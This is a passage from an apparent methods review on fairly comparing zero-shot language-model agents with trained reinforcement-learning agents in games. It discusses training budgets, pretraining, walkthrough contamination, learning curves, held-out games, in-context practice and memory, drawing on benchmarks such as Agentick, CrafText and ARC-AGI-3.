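| Environment steps | Actions taken in the game | The language model, which starts with knowledge from text | No |
| Plays | Runs from start to end | The language model, and any agent whose plays last longer | No |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations, or hours on a given processor | The trained agent, whose network is usually much smaller | Yes, but nobody can say what share belongs to one game |
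| Money | The cost of training and running the agent | The language model for a few plays, the trained agent for many | Partly, through the price of using the model |
| Demonstrations | Examples of good play by a person or program | An agent that can learn from examples | Only if someone could count the examples in the text |
| Reward information | How often, and in how much detail, the agent learns how well it is doing | The language model when rewards are rare, because it can read the goal | No |
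| Tuning effort | Settings, prompts and checkpoints tried before the final test | The agent that works well without adjustment | No, since the developer's own tuning served many other tasks |

*Environment steps* are the usual choice in reinforcement learning. They don't depend on the hardware, and a step means the same thing for both agents. Researchers should state whether the count covers all parallel copies of the game, since this could change the DRRN's 50,000 steps to 800,000. The number of steps allowed in the test also matters. Cui and colleagues stopped each play after 100 steps to limit costs. In the 54 games in their collection written by people for people to play, even following a walkthrough would have earned only 57% of the points by then.

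*Plays* are easier to picture but vary in length. An agent that dies after ten steps gets far less experience from 500 plays than one that survives for 200 steps. A budget in plays therefore gives more practice to agents that already play well.

*Computation* is the only one of the seven units in which a researcher could state the full size of pretraining, but it is hard to decide how much of that total to count towards the game. Counting all of it would let the trained agent practise for longer than is useful, while counting none would ignore pretraining. Dividing the total by the number of tasks people use the language model for would make the amount depend on the model's popularity, which has nothing to do with the game.

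*Money* suits comparisons of agents as deployed, such as the game studio's. In the Agentick benchmark, Berseth spent about $180 running GPT-5 mini for 3,700 test plays, or about 5 cents per play. Training the PPO agents took about 150 hours on a graphics processor, which would cost $300 at an assumed price of $2 per hour. Each play after that costs very little. The language model would therefore be cheaper in total for up to roughly 6,200 plays, and PPO would be cheaper beyond that. The provider's price may also include a share of the pretraining cost, which is spread over all its customers.

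*Demonstrations* can train an agent without adding to its count of reinforcement-learning steps. *ZeroHero* lists a small agent for the game Crafter as having no reinforcement learning, but that agent had learned from about 4.4 million decisions by a larger language model. Its weights started at random, so it benefited from pretraining only through the larger model's decisions. Demonstrations may also help only once reinforcement learning begins. *Odysseus* (2026) trained a vision-language model to play five levels of a video game. Imitating examples produced no observable gain by itself, but reinforcement learning worked better on all five levels when it started from the model trained by imitation.

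*Reward information* can differ even when two agents take the same steps. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model the code of the reward function, while the standard RL agents received only the numbers it produced. The language model can read in the code what earns a reward before taking its first step, whereas an RL agent has to encounter a reward to learn this.

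*Tuning effort* is the easiest budget to leave out of a paper. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill reported the best of several RL algorithms in most of their tasks, which helped the RL side. Berseth tried four combinations of input format and prompt on each Qwen model and reported the best one, which helped the language models.

### Why steps and pretraining have no exchange rate

A researcher could credit the language model's pretraining as k steps of practice. A natural choice for k is the number of steps an agent trained from scratch needs to reach the language model's score. That number is specific to one model, one algorithm and one game. It would have to be roughly the same across games to serve as an exchange rate between pretraining and practice.

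Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill ran an experiment that comes close to measuring k. Their method, PromptPO, gives Gemini 3 Pro a description of a task in Python code, including the observations, the available actions and the reward function, but not how the environment responds to actions. The model writes ten programs that choose actions, and each program is tested on the task. The model then receives the best program and its results and writes ten more. Because the model learns from these tests, it isn't a zero-shot agent, but it needs few tests. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their comparison with RL "intentionally asymmetric" because they wanted to find out how far pretraining can replace interaction.

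The answer varied widely across their 19 tasks. In a simulation of pandemic lockdowns, PromptPO needed less than a sixtieth of the steps that PPO did. In Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, it scored about as well as the best RL algorithm but needed many more steps. In four other tasks that involved setting forces on a robot's joints, it never caught up. So k would be large for lockdowns and negligible for Swimmer, and the four other robot tasks would need a penalty instead of a credit. An average over the 19 tasks would depend mostly on which tasks were chosen.

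The value of text depends on what it is about, so word count is a poor measure of how many steps it saves. A single sentence in a guide that mentions the card game on the ferry's deck can replace the one playthrough that reveals it, while a million pages on ferries that never mention the game cannot.

Some of what a language model learns from text isn't specific to any environment. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill generated five random grid worlds, which the model could not have read about, and didn't tell it which squares were dangerous. It wrote programs that combined well-known route-planning methods with estimates of how each kind of square behaved. These programs matched the best RL algorithm on all five grids with far fewer steps, although neither approach came close to optimal play on two of them. A PPO agent that takes more steps learns more about the grid, but it doesn't gain the knowledge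 of route planning that the model got from text.

A researcher can still choose a budget without a way to convert pretraining into environment steps. Environment steps are the best unit for comparing trained and zero-shot agents, provided that the report presents pretraining as a separate difference and does not assign it a number of steps. The comparison then shows only how many steps a particular training method needs to match a particular pretrained model on these tasks.

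### Game guides and the meaning of "zero-shot"

A language model still counts as zero-shot if it learned a walkthrough of the game in pretraining, even though a walkthrough records what someone else found through practice. The model may therefore start with information, such as the location of the treasure, that a trained agent could only get by playing.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill tested a model on a maze task with a publicly documented map. The model had no internet access and no information about the walls, but it reproduced the map from memory. The researchers replaced the map with a new one so that the model had to explore.

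Other researchers have looked for such knowledge before measuring play. *FlashAdventure* (2025) asked two models about specific situations in adventure games. GPT-4o's answers to three of ten questions showed signs of memorised or invented game content. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers showed no signs of memorisation, yet it played better. In one case GPT-4o had game-specific knowledge but then failed to take the corresponding action. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) shuffled images from the first level of *Super Mario Bros* and asked models to put them in order. A few models did moderately well, but this ability didn't predict how far they got in the game.

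A low score is weaker evidence against contamination than is commonly argued, because a model could have seen a walkthrough and failed to use it. *Playing With AI* (2026) found that models completed about 10% of the 1977 text adventure *Zork*. It acknowledges that they may have seen walkthroughs but takes the low scores as a sign of little or no contamination. Cui and colleagues tested how well models use a guide with a version of the children's game Simon Says, in which the model receives the complete list of correct actions at the start. Only nine of their 34 models scored highly in the hardest version. Newer models probably follow such lists more reliably, so a memorised guide would help them more.

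Contamination can affect harm scores as well as points. If a guide to the ferry game explains that a stolen ticket leads to the card game, a model that has memorized the guide may steal the ticket the first time it plays. Its harm score would then partly reflect what earlier players discovered.

New or randomly generated games prevent a model from relying on memory of a particular map or plot. They don't remove its general knowledge, and the boundary between that knowledge and memory of a specific game is unclear. *lmgame-Bench*, for example, deliberately ignores the possibility that a model knows a brick with a question mark may contain a mushroom. That fact comes from the Mario games, but any person who has played one would know it too.

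### Why one budget is not enough

A trained agent has a different score after every amount of training. Its *learning curve* gives its average test score L(n) after n training steps. A zero-shot agent has no training steps, so its curve is a horizontal line at whatever score it gets. In this made-up example, each of the three agents comes first at some budget:

| Training steps | Trained agent A | Trained agent B | Zero-shot agent |
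|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 28 | 10 | 30 |
| 500,000 | 36 | 27 | 30 |
| 1 million | 38 | 45 | 30 |
| 2 million | 39 | 60 | 30 |

If the agents were compared only at 100,000 training steps, the zero-shot agent would rank first. A would rank first at 500,000 steps, and B from 1 million steps onward. Each result would be accurate, but a reader who saw only one of them would not know that the ranking changes with the training budget.

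*Steps-to-threshold* turns the question around by fixing the score and asking how much training an agent needs to reach it:

T(τ) = the smallest n for which L(n) ≥ τ

A reaches a threshold τ of 25 points within 100,000 steps, and B needs between 100,000 and 500,000. With a threshold of 50, B needs between 1 and 2 million steps, and A doesn't reach it within 2 million. The correct entry for A is then "more than 2 million", since A might reach 50 later or never. A single threshold can therefore mislead just as a single budget can. A useful threshold for comparing trained and zero-shot agents is the zero-shot agent's own score, because that is where the curves cross.

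*ZeroHero* shows that the training budget can determine which agent scores higher. Its small visual agent for Crafter unlocked an average of 8.96 achievements per game after imitation alone, 18.48 after 50 million steps of reinforcement learning and 19.19 after a billion. The published averages for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were 16.90 and 15.00, so the small agent overtook both models somewhere in the first 50 million steps. Crafter's standard limit of one million steps falls within that range. The last 950 million steps added less than one achievement per game. The language models received text and the small agent received images, so the point at which it overtook them would probably change if they had the same input.

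### Agentick

Berseth designed Agentick so that both kinds of agent could play the same tasks under the same rules. Its 37 tasks, such as finding keys or herding sheep, each have four difficulty levels, making 148 combinations. A number called a random seed determines each layout. Every agent plays the same 25 layouts per combination, or 3,700 plays in total. Training uses a separate set of seeds, so a trained agent is tested on new layouts of a familiar task.

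This formula gives the score on the scale from random play to the hand-written solver:

score = (agent's return − random agent's return) ÷ (solver's return − random agent's return)

The return is the total reward in a play. If random play earns 2 points, the solver earns 12 and the agent earns 5, the agent's score is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. The overall score is an average across the tasks. Berseth evaluated 31 configurations, among them the following:

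| Agent | Practice in Agentick | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 250,000 moves by the solvers | 0.447 | 0.38 to 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 120,000 moves by the solvers | 0.354 | 0.29 to 0.41 |
| GPT-5 mini | None | 0.309 | Not reported |
| PPO | 2 million steps | 0.287 | 0.21 to 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning | None | 0.228 | 0.16 to 0.29 |
| PPO | 500,000 steps | 0.226 | 0.17 to 0.29 |
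| PPO, sparse reward | 500,000 steps | 0.074 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning | None | 0.023 | Not reported |

How PPO compares with Qwen3.5-4B depends on the training budget. After 500,000 steps the two are level, at 0.226 and 0.228. After 2 million, PPO leads Qwen by 0.059 but is still slightly behind GPT-5 mini. The lead over Qwen is uncertain because the intervals overlap. An interval for the difference between the two agents would be more informative, because both played the same layouts. Berseth trained only one network per combination, so the intervals don't measure how much PPO's score would change if training were repeated.

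Reward information mattered more than the number of steps. The main PPO agents received *dense* rewards, which give credit for progress during a play. With *sparse* rewards, which arrive only at the end, PPO scored 0.074 after 500,000 steps, about a third of its dense-reward score. Quadrupling the steps raised the dense-reward score by only about a quarter. A researcher who matched only the number of steps could have reported PPO as level with Qwen or far behind it, depending on the type of reward used.

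Berseth also tested PPO at intervals during training and published learning curves for 126 of the 148 networks. The average success rate rose from 0.243 at 500,000 steps to 0.329 at 1 million, 0.377 at 1.5 million and 0.393 at 2 million. Linear interpolation gives a steps-to-threshold of about 1.2 million for a success rate of 0.35. PPO didn't reach 0.40 within the budget. These rates come from single test plays, smoothed over time, and should not be compared with the scores in the table. The gain per half million steps shrank from 0.086 to 0.016, so more of the same training would probably add little, though Berseth notes that longer runs or other algorithms might give different results.

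The average also depends on the mix of tasks, and a different mix could have put either PPO or GPT-5 mini first. After 2 million steps, PPO scored higher than GPT-5 mini on the easy versions of the tasks (0.606 against 0.494) but lower on the hardest (0.104 against 0.189). PPO also scored much higher on tasks with other characters, such as herding or chasing (0.432 against 0.150), but much lower on tasks that required adapting to changed rules or noisy observations (0.163 against 0.437).

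The fine-tuned model led the table after learning from 250,000 moves across all tasks, whereas the PPO networks took 296 million steps in total, almost 1,200 times as many. But the fine-tuned model was already pretrained, and all its training moves came from a solver that could look up the shortest path to any object. One fine-tuned model also played all the tasks, while PPO had a separate network for each combination. Comparing steps alone would therefore make the fine-tuned model look far more efficient, while counting only demonstrations would leave out all of PPO's training.

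A zero-shot language model's score isn't fixed either, since it depends on the prompt. Asking for reasoning multiplied the score of every Qwen model Berseth tested by about three to ten, without any additional steps in the game. It used more computation during the test, which a training budget doesn't count. PPO after 500,000 steps therefore either matched Qwen3.5-4B or scored ten times as high, depending on the prompt.

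The inputs also differed, since PPO saw small greyscale images and the language models in the table read a grid of characters. When Berseth replaced the grid with a description in sentences, Qwen3.5-4B's score with reasoning fell from 0.228 to 0.181. Berseth says that the agents are "not compute-, supervision-, or modality-matched". The benchmark keeps the tasks, layouts and scoring the same and reports the remaining differences, which is about as much as a comparison between such different agents can do.

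### Two training methods with the same starting point

Researchers can match budgets much more closely when both agents start from the same model, because the pretraining is then identical. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a language model by reinforcement learning. The existing method, GraphGPO, assigns credit to actions using a map of the situations the agent has visited. The new one, MCGPO, adds direct comparisons between different actions taken in similar situations. Both methods used the same starting weights, tasks and optimiser settings, with 128 plays per update for 250 updates. Zhang and colleagues ran each method three times, in a text simulation of household chores and in a simulated online shop.

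Equal updates still didn't mean equal steps, because the plays differed in length. Zhang and colleagues therefore also paired checkpoints of their smallest model whose total training steps differed by less than 1%. They chose the pairs by step count alone, without regard to the scores. These are the results for the shop:

| Run | GraphGPO: updates, steps | MCGPO: updates, steps | GraphGPO success | MCGPO success |
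|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250, 174,190 | 215, 173,006 | 75.00% | 80.47% |
| 1 | 250, 188,293 | 230, 187,096 | 77.34% | 78.91% |
| 2 | 250, 172,791 | 200, 171,773 | 75.78% | 78.91% |

In run 2, MCGPO took almost as many steps in 200 updates as GraphGPO did in 250. MCGPO was ahead by 3 percentage points with equal steps but behind by almost 9 with equal updates, because its success rate after 250 updates was only 67.19%. Some of the change between these comparisons is probably due to chance, since each success rate comes from one attempt at each of 128 tasks and has a standard error of about 4 points.

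Results can be imprecise even when training budgets are closely matched. With nearly equal steps, MCGPO's average advantage was 3.39 points in the shop (95% interval −1.50 to 8.27) and 2.60 points in the household tasks (95% interval −13.90 to 19.11). The difference in steps is too small to explain either advantage, but three runs are too few to rule out chance.

The methods also differed in reward information. In the shop, MCGPO used details from the program that scores purchases, such as how many requested features a product had, and standard GraphGPO didn't. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by testing a version of GraphGPO with extra rewards based on the same kind of information. In a single run with the smallest model, it succeeded in 69.84% of the tasks, compared with 78.13% for MCGPO and 76.25% for standard GraphGPO. The information did not help GraphGPO, at least when given as extra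 rewards of that size.

A remaining difference is acceptable when it is the one being studied. *ZeroHero* trained the same small agents further, either with PPO alone or with PPO plus lessons from a larger model, and compared them after equal numbers of steps. The success rate was higher with the lessons in a simulated shop (67.2% versus 50.0%) but lower in household tasks that required asking questions (83.3% versus 93.3%). Because the agents shared a starting point and a step budget, the lessons are the most likely cause of both differences.

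## How can both agents be given the same chance to learn?

Giving both agents the same number of practice steps only helps an agent that can retain something from them. Suppose Pan and colleagues had let GPT-4 play each MACHIAVELLI game 500 times before the test. It would have started the last playthrough exactly as it started the first, because its weights were fixed and their harness put only the current scene in its context.

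Researchers can give the agents a more equal chance to learn by letting the language model practise in a form it can use, testing both agents on games neither has practised, or putting both in an unfamiliar game and counting every action from the start. These designs leave the model's pretraining in place, so they can only equalise what the agents learn from the games.

### Earlier plays in the context

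The simplest form of practice is to show the model a record of its earlier plays and their rewards, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) writes the context for play t as:

C(t) = ( φ(τ₁, r₁), φ(τ₂, r₂), …, φ(τₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁) )

Here τ₁ is the record of the first play, r₁ is its reward, and φ is the rule that turns them into text. The rule can copy the whole record or shorten it.

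In the ferry game, a model that bought a ticket and asked the cook for work would see those two choices and its reward of 4 at the start of its second play. If it then tried stealing the ticket and joined the card game, for a reward of 10, it would see both records at the start of its third play and could compare the rewards.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on the 30 tasks of ScienceWorld by adding the actions, observations, rewards and outcome of each play to the next prompt. In one version, the instructions alternated between trying something different from all earlier attempts and making the best possible attempt in light of the most successful ones. GPT-4.1 mini improved over repeated plays, and its final score was about 20% higher than those of the other methods tested.

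Another of their experiments suggests that the record of earlier attempts helps, beyond any improvement from simply having more attempts. In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. It solved 49% of the puzzles at least once when every attempt started afresh, and 90% when the context contained its earlier attempts and their scores. GPT-4.1 produced the scores itself by estimating whether each step could still lead to 24, so it received no outside feedback.

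Song and colleagues conclude that language models carry out reinforcement learning within their context. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* argues that when the context consists of unedited plays and rewards, the process is closer to learning from examples. The disagreement affects how well practice in context matches a DRRN's practice. Q-learning raises the estimated values of actions that led to high rewards, whereas a model that mostly imitates could repeat a bad play because it appears in the context. Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to 0, so imitation is probably not the whole explanation in their experiments.

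A model can also have useful experience in its context and fail to use it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained a model specifically to learn from earlier plays. They gave Qwen3-8B three consecutive plays of the same task, kept all of them in its context, and rewarded it for the number of plays it won. A first play spent exploring could therefore pay off later. Training used five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, and the test used two others, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same five games with a reward for winning single plays. These are the success rates on the third play, with the first row worked out from the gains they report:

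| Qwen3-8B | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Trained to win single plays | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Trained to win across three plays | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The model without additional training explored little after a failure. When it failed its first play, it reached an average of 1.64 new states in the second, compared with 4.69 for the model trained across three plays. Adding earlier plays to a prompt therefore gives a model the chance to learn but doesn't ensure that it will, so researchers should check whether its score rises from one play to the next before describing it as practised.

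The main weakness of this design is the length of the record. Lin and colleagues stopped at three plays so that the complete history would fit into Qwen3's context of 32,768 tokens (words or word fragments), and each play of their maze lasted at most nine steps. If a scene and its choices took 200 tokens, a record of the DRRN's 50,000 practice steps in a MACHIAVELLI game would be 10 million tokens long.

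### Written lessons between plays

A harness can save space by keeping lessons instead of records. In Reflexion, a 2023 method, the model writes down what went wrong after each play and receives these notes in the next one. In the ferry game, a note might read "Arrive on the deck with money, because the card game pays 10." Such a note takes up little space even after hundreds of plays.

The lessons can also be wrong or unhelpful. In the Game of 24, Reflexion solved 44% of the puzzles, less than half as many as the method that showed the model its earlier attempts and their scores. Song and colleagues point out that a model may invent faults in its own work and that these errors can build up over repeated revisions.

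Even accurate notes can mislead an agent about what to do first. Nguyen and Shareghi (2024), in *One STEP at a time*, describe a ScienceWorld task in which the agent must find a thermometer and measure the temperature of a substance in the living room. Agents without a separate planning component went straight to the substance, even when their notes correctly gave the thermometer's location, and lost 100 points for skipping a step. Notes about the substance made the problem worse.

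Nguyen and Shareghi also compared agents that had practised in quite different ways. Their table covers 18 ScienceWorld tasks and includes these average scores out of 100:

| Agent | Score | How it used experience |
|---|---|---|
| DRRN | 16.7 | Reinforcement learning on its weights |
| ReAct | 29.6 | Reasoning between actions within a play |
| Reflexion | 39.4 | Written reflections on earlier plays |
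| CLIN | 57.2 | Written notes on cause and effect, best of five plays |
| STEP | 67.4 | The same kind of notes plus a planner, best of five plays |

Nguyen and Shareghi say the language-model agents outscore reinforcement learning because they generalise better, but the table can't establish that. The scores for the DRRN, ReAct and Reflexion come from earlier papers, and Nguyen and Shareghi do not state the DRRN's training budget. If its score comes from the training described in *ScienceWorld*, the budget was 800,000 steps. STEP could take at most 185 steps over five plays of a short task and 350 over five plays of a long one.

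STEP therefore had much less practice, but the scoring rule helped it. Nguyen and Shareghi kept the highest score from the five plays, which raises the result even if an agent learns nothing. For example, an agent that scores 100 in 30% of its plays and 0 in the rest averages 30, but its best score out of five plays averages 100 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or about 83.

The comparison between STEP and CLIN is much better controlled. Nguyen and Shareghi ran both with GPT-4o mini for the same number of plays, and removing STEP's planner lowered its score by 10.9 points, to about CLIN's level. An equally well-controlled comparison of the DRRN with language-model agents would report the score on each play separately and show the DRRN's score both after the same number of plays as the language-model agents and after full training.

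### Reinforcement learning on the model's weights

Researchers can also train the language model by reinforcement learning, so that both agents learn by updating their weights. This usually produces large gains in the training environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B separately in five environments. Its score out of 100 rose from 28.59 to 86.50 in a simulated online shop and from 26.56 to 92.00 in simulated household chores.

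How much such practice appears to help depends on the number of actions allowed in the test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen3-4B to cross a grid in the game FrozenLake with up to 70 turns per play. They then tested it with smaller limits and counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded:

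| Qwen3-4B | 25% of the turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3% | 49.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| After standard training | 28.7% | 55.1% | 68.1% | 72.4% |
| After training with varied limits | 37.6% | 61.1% | 72.0% | 73.5% |

Standard training raised the model's success rate by almost 11 percentage points when it had all 70 turns, but slightly lowered it when the model had only a quarter of them. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to the model having mainly become better at recovering from errors, which takes extra turns. Given the same situation, the trained model chose a better action than the untrained one in only 42.8% of cases, but that share rose to 65.7% when the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice. Varying the turn limit during training largely solved the problem.

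A researcher who gives both agents the same practice but ends the test early could wrongly conclude that the practice had no effect. Repeating the test with several length limits would reveal this mistake, just as testing at several points in training produces a learning curve.

Training the language model's weights gives the two agents the most similar amount of practice, since both can take the same number of steps in the same games. But the experiment then compares two trained agents with different networks and pretraining, and its result doesn't apply to the model most people use, which hasn't been trained on the games. This method also requires access to the model's weights, which companies often don't provide, and the training may change how much harm the model does.

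### Testing on held-out games

Researchers can keep the trained agent from practicing on the test games instead of giving the language model practice. They train the agent on one set of games, fix its weights and test both agents on another set. In MACHIAVELLI, they could train a single DRRN on the 104 games outside the test set and test it on the other 30. The DRRN could then no longer rely on having already found the most rewarding path through each test game.

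The meaning of the result depends on how new the test games are. Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues (2025), in *CrafText Benchmark*, built a test in which an agent follows written instructions in Craftax, an extended version of the game Crafter. One part of the test, called "new objects", asks for combinations of tasks that did not occur in training. Volovikova and colleagues consider it the only part in which trained agents and language models can validly be compared, because both meet the combinations for the first time. These are the success rates on the easy version:

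| Agent | Practice in Craftax | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T+ | Yes | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| FiLM | Yes | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| PPO-T | Yes | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Dynalang | Yes | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Small 24B | No | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| QwQ-32B | No | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | No | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Testing on held-out combinations removed part of the trained agents' advantage. The three best trained agents lost between 38% and 50% of their success rate. The language models lost little because no combination was more familiar to them than any other.

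The comparison is still unequal because the new combinations use only objects from training, and the world works by the same rules. To place a stone, for example, the player has to collect wood, make a table, make a pickaxe and then mine the stone. The first three agents in the table had up to a billion training steps to learn such sequences. The language models had to work them out from the instruction, a description of nearby objects and whatever they had learned about similar games in pretraining. The test therefore measures whether trained agents can recombine familiar skills and whether language models can play an unfamiliar game.

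Two details make the gap harder to interpret. PPO-T+, the best trained agent, received a plan of up to five steps that GPT-4 had written for each instruction, so it also benefited from a language model's pretraining. Without the plan, the same kind of agent scored 0.34. Volovikova and colleagues note that better prompts could significantly improve the language models' results, and that they did not try to optimise the prompts. The language models' harness may have greatly affected their scores, as SPRING's notes and questions did in the original Crafter.

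Evaluators could give the language models the rules in writing or let them practise on the training instructions. Alternatively, they could test both agents on a game not used in training, so that neither knows the rules. The second option is harder for the trained agent than it may appear, because much of what an agent learns through reinforcement learning applies only to its training environment.

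Xi and colleagues tested each of their trained models in the four environments it had not been trained in. The average gain over the untrained model was 3.44 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.32 for a smaller model, but results varied widely. Training the larger model to answer questions with a search engine raised its score in the online shop from 28.59 to 47.07, probably because both tasks reward precise searches. Training it in BabyAI, a grid world, lowered its shop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model came to depend on the list, which the shop doesn't provide.

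These models were pretrained on general text. A small network such as a DRRN has less prior knowledge to use in a new game, so it would probably transfer even less. A near-random score on held-out games would show that its training did not transfer, but would be little evidence of how it behaves after it has learned to play well. Researchers should therefore report the trained agent's scores on both familiar and new games.

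What training rewards also matters. Lin and colleagues trained two models on the same five games, which did not include Mastermind. The model rewarded for single wins got worse at Mastermind, while the model rewarded across three plays more than doubled its success rate. Training an agent to explore and adjust can prepare it for an unfamiliar game better than training it to win familiar ones. Their test combined the two approaches described so far, training on other games and a chance to learn from earlier plays of the new one.

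Held-out games are best for testing claims about general tendencies. If an agent learned to steal in one set of games and also steals in new ones before it could know that theft earns points there, training has probably changed more than its behaviour in the original games. If it steals only where theft earned points in training, the harm is specific to those games.

### Counting every action in a new game

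Researchers can also let both agents learn during the test. They put both in a game that neither has seen and count every action, including those used to learn how the game works. The DRRN's 50,000 practice steps in the MACHIAVELLI experiment did not count against its score, but they would under this design.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, held such a contest in the summer of 2025 to try out its benchmark ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), teams could train and test their agents on three public games, and the organisers then ran the agents on three private ones. The games resemble simple video games, divided into levels. In one of the public games, the player has to change a symbol into the right form and carry it across a map. Seven entries achieved the following results:

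| Entry | Method | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network that learns which actions have an effect | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited states and a small learned network | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Exploration with a map of visited screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
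| Fluxonian | Language model with a special-purpose programming language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play with a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, often crashed | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

StochasticGoose had to learn from scratch while every action counted. In one public game, it clicked almost 350 times without effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded. It completed more than three times as many levels as Fluxonian, but used about 14,200 actions per completed level, compared with about 2,400 for Fluxonian.

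The ranking of agents depends on whether they are scored on levels finished or on efficiency. ARC Prize scores efficiency by comparing the number of actions an agent needs for each level with the number people need. In a simplified version, an agent's score for a finished level is the human number divided by its own, up to 100%. An unfinished level scores zero, and the game score is the average over all levels. Suppose a game has six levels and people need 50 actions for each. An agent that finishes all six with 5,000 actions each gets 1% for the game. An agent that finishes only the first level, with 100 actions, gets 50% for that level and 8.3% for the game.

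This explains how Tomas Engine, which completed one level, could score slightly higher than an entry that completed 12, and why Blind Squirrel placed second although Fluxonian had a higher score. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, teams competed to complete the most levels.

The number of completed levels and the efficiency score suit different purposes. The first indicates how far an agent can get when taking many actions isn't a problem, as in a simulator. Efficiency matters more when each action costs money or can't be undone. ARC Prize found that random search could solve some of the preview games, so completing many levels was weak evidence of learning. The efficiency score penalises random search, but it can depend heavily on one or two levels that an agent happened to finish quickly.

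In games that award points and can be replayed, a quantity called regret includes the cost of learning. Lin and colleagues define it as:

regret after T plays = T × J* − expected total points over the T plays

J* is the average number of points per play under the best possible policy, which is 10 in the ferry game. An agent that earns 4, 1 and 10 points in its first three plays has lost 15 points compared with the best policy. An agent that averages 4 points for 200 plays and always earns 10 after that has lost 1,200. Both agents would score 10 on a test after practice. Researchers may not know J* for a long game, but it is the same for both agents, so they can compare the agents' total points over the same number of plays.

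Agents can have advantages from before the test even when the game is new to both. A language model benefits from its pretraining from the first action, and people design each agent for the kind of game they expect. ARC Prize's contestants had a month to work with the public games. Counting actions also leaves out computation, so an agent that reasons at length before each move looks more efficient than one that learns by trying things out. The preview had only three private games. It also compared complete entries from different teams, so, like any comparison of agents as deployed, it can't show how much of the gap between StochasticGoose and Fluxonian came from using a learning network rather than a language model.

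The 2025 scores are also too old to rank current systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) lists the top three open-source entries in a later contest as of 30 June 2026, all of which use language models. The Duck, by the team behind StochasticGoose, came first. It runs Qwen 3.6 27B, which writes and executes Python code to examine the game and choose actions. The second- and third-place entries show Gemma-4-31B pictures of the game and keep written reflections. A second milestone was due to close on 30 September.

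The same team switched from a small learning network to a language model, which suggests that language models had become more competitive in unfamiliar games, although the contests had different games and rules. The team attributes its gains to better base models and to using images as well as text, and found that hand-made tools worsened the results. The Duck can store what it learns about a game only in its context. When the context fills up, the harness deletes the oldest messages, which can include discoveries from early in the game.

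## How much memory and context should each agent have?

The Duck's harness deletes the oldest messages when the context is full. This does little harm if the current screen shows everything relevant to the next move, as a chessboard almost does. But many games show less. For example, a character may tell the player a password in the first scene that a guard asks for twenty scenes later. This is called *partial observability*, which means that the agent receives only part of the information that determines what happens next. To play well, the agent needs to keep information from earlier scenes, so researchers have to decide how much each agent may keep.

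### Policies with and without memory

*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) models the tasks of language-model agents as partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of such problems. This framework separates the *state*, everything about the game that affects what can happen next, from the *observation*, what the agent receives. It also specifies the available actions, the reward, how likely each next state is after an action, and how likely each observation is in a state.

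The history at step n contains every observation o and action a so far:

hₙ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ)

A *memoryless policy*, π(a | oₙ), chooses an action from the latest observation alone, while a policy that uses history, π(a | hₙ), chooses from the whole record. The difference matters when two histories end in the same observation but require different actions. A memoryless policy treats them alike, so it can't always be right in both.

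A memoryless agent can't detect that it is repeating itself. Suppose a corridor has a locked door and an open one, and trying the locked door leads back to the corridor. A memoryless agent that always makes the same choice in the same scene may try the locked door forever. One that chooses between the doors at random gets out after two attempts on average, and an agent with history needs at most two.

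An agent does not need its complete history. In principle, a summary of that history, which Jiang and colleagues call a *belief state*, can contain everything the agent needs to make the best decision. To answer the guard's question, for example, the agent only needs to remember the password.

### A game with two doors

In scene 1 of a hypothetical five-scene game, a gardener truthfully tells the player which of two doors is safe. Scenes 2 to 4 lead through a house and contain no further clue. In scene 5 the player chooses a door, and the text is the same whichever door is safe. The safe door earns 10 points and the other earns nothing.

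In one version of the game, the safe door is the same in every play. In the other, the program picks it at random before each play and changes the gardener's words to match. If the trained agents have practised enough and the language model understands the clue, they choose the safe door this often:

| Agent | Safe door never changes | Safe door changes at random |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, current scene only | 100% | 50% |
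| Trained, with history | 100% | 100% |
| Zero-shot, current scene only | 50% | 50% |
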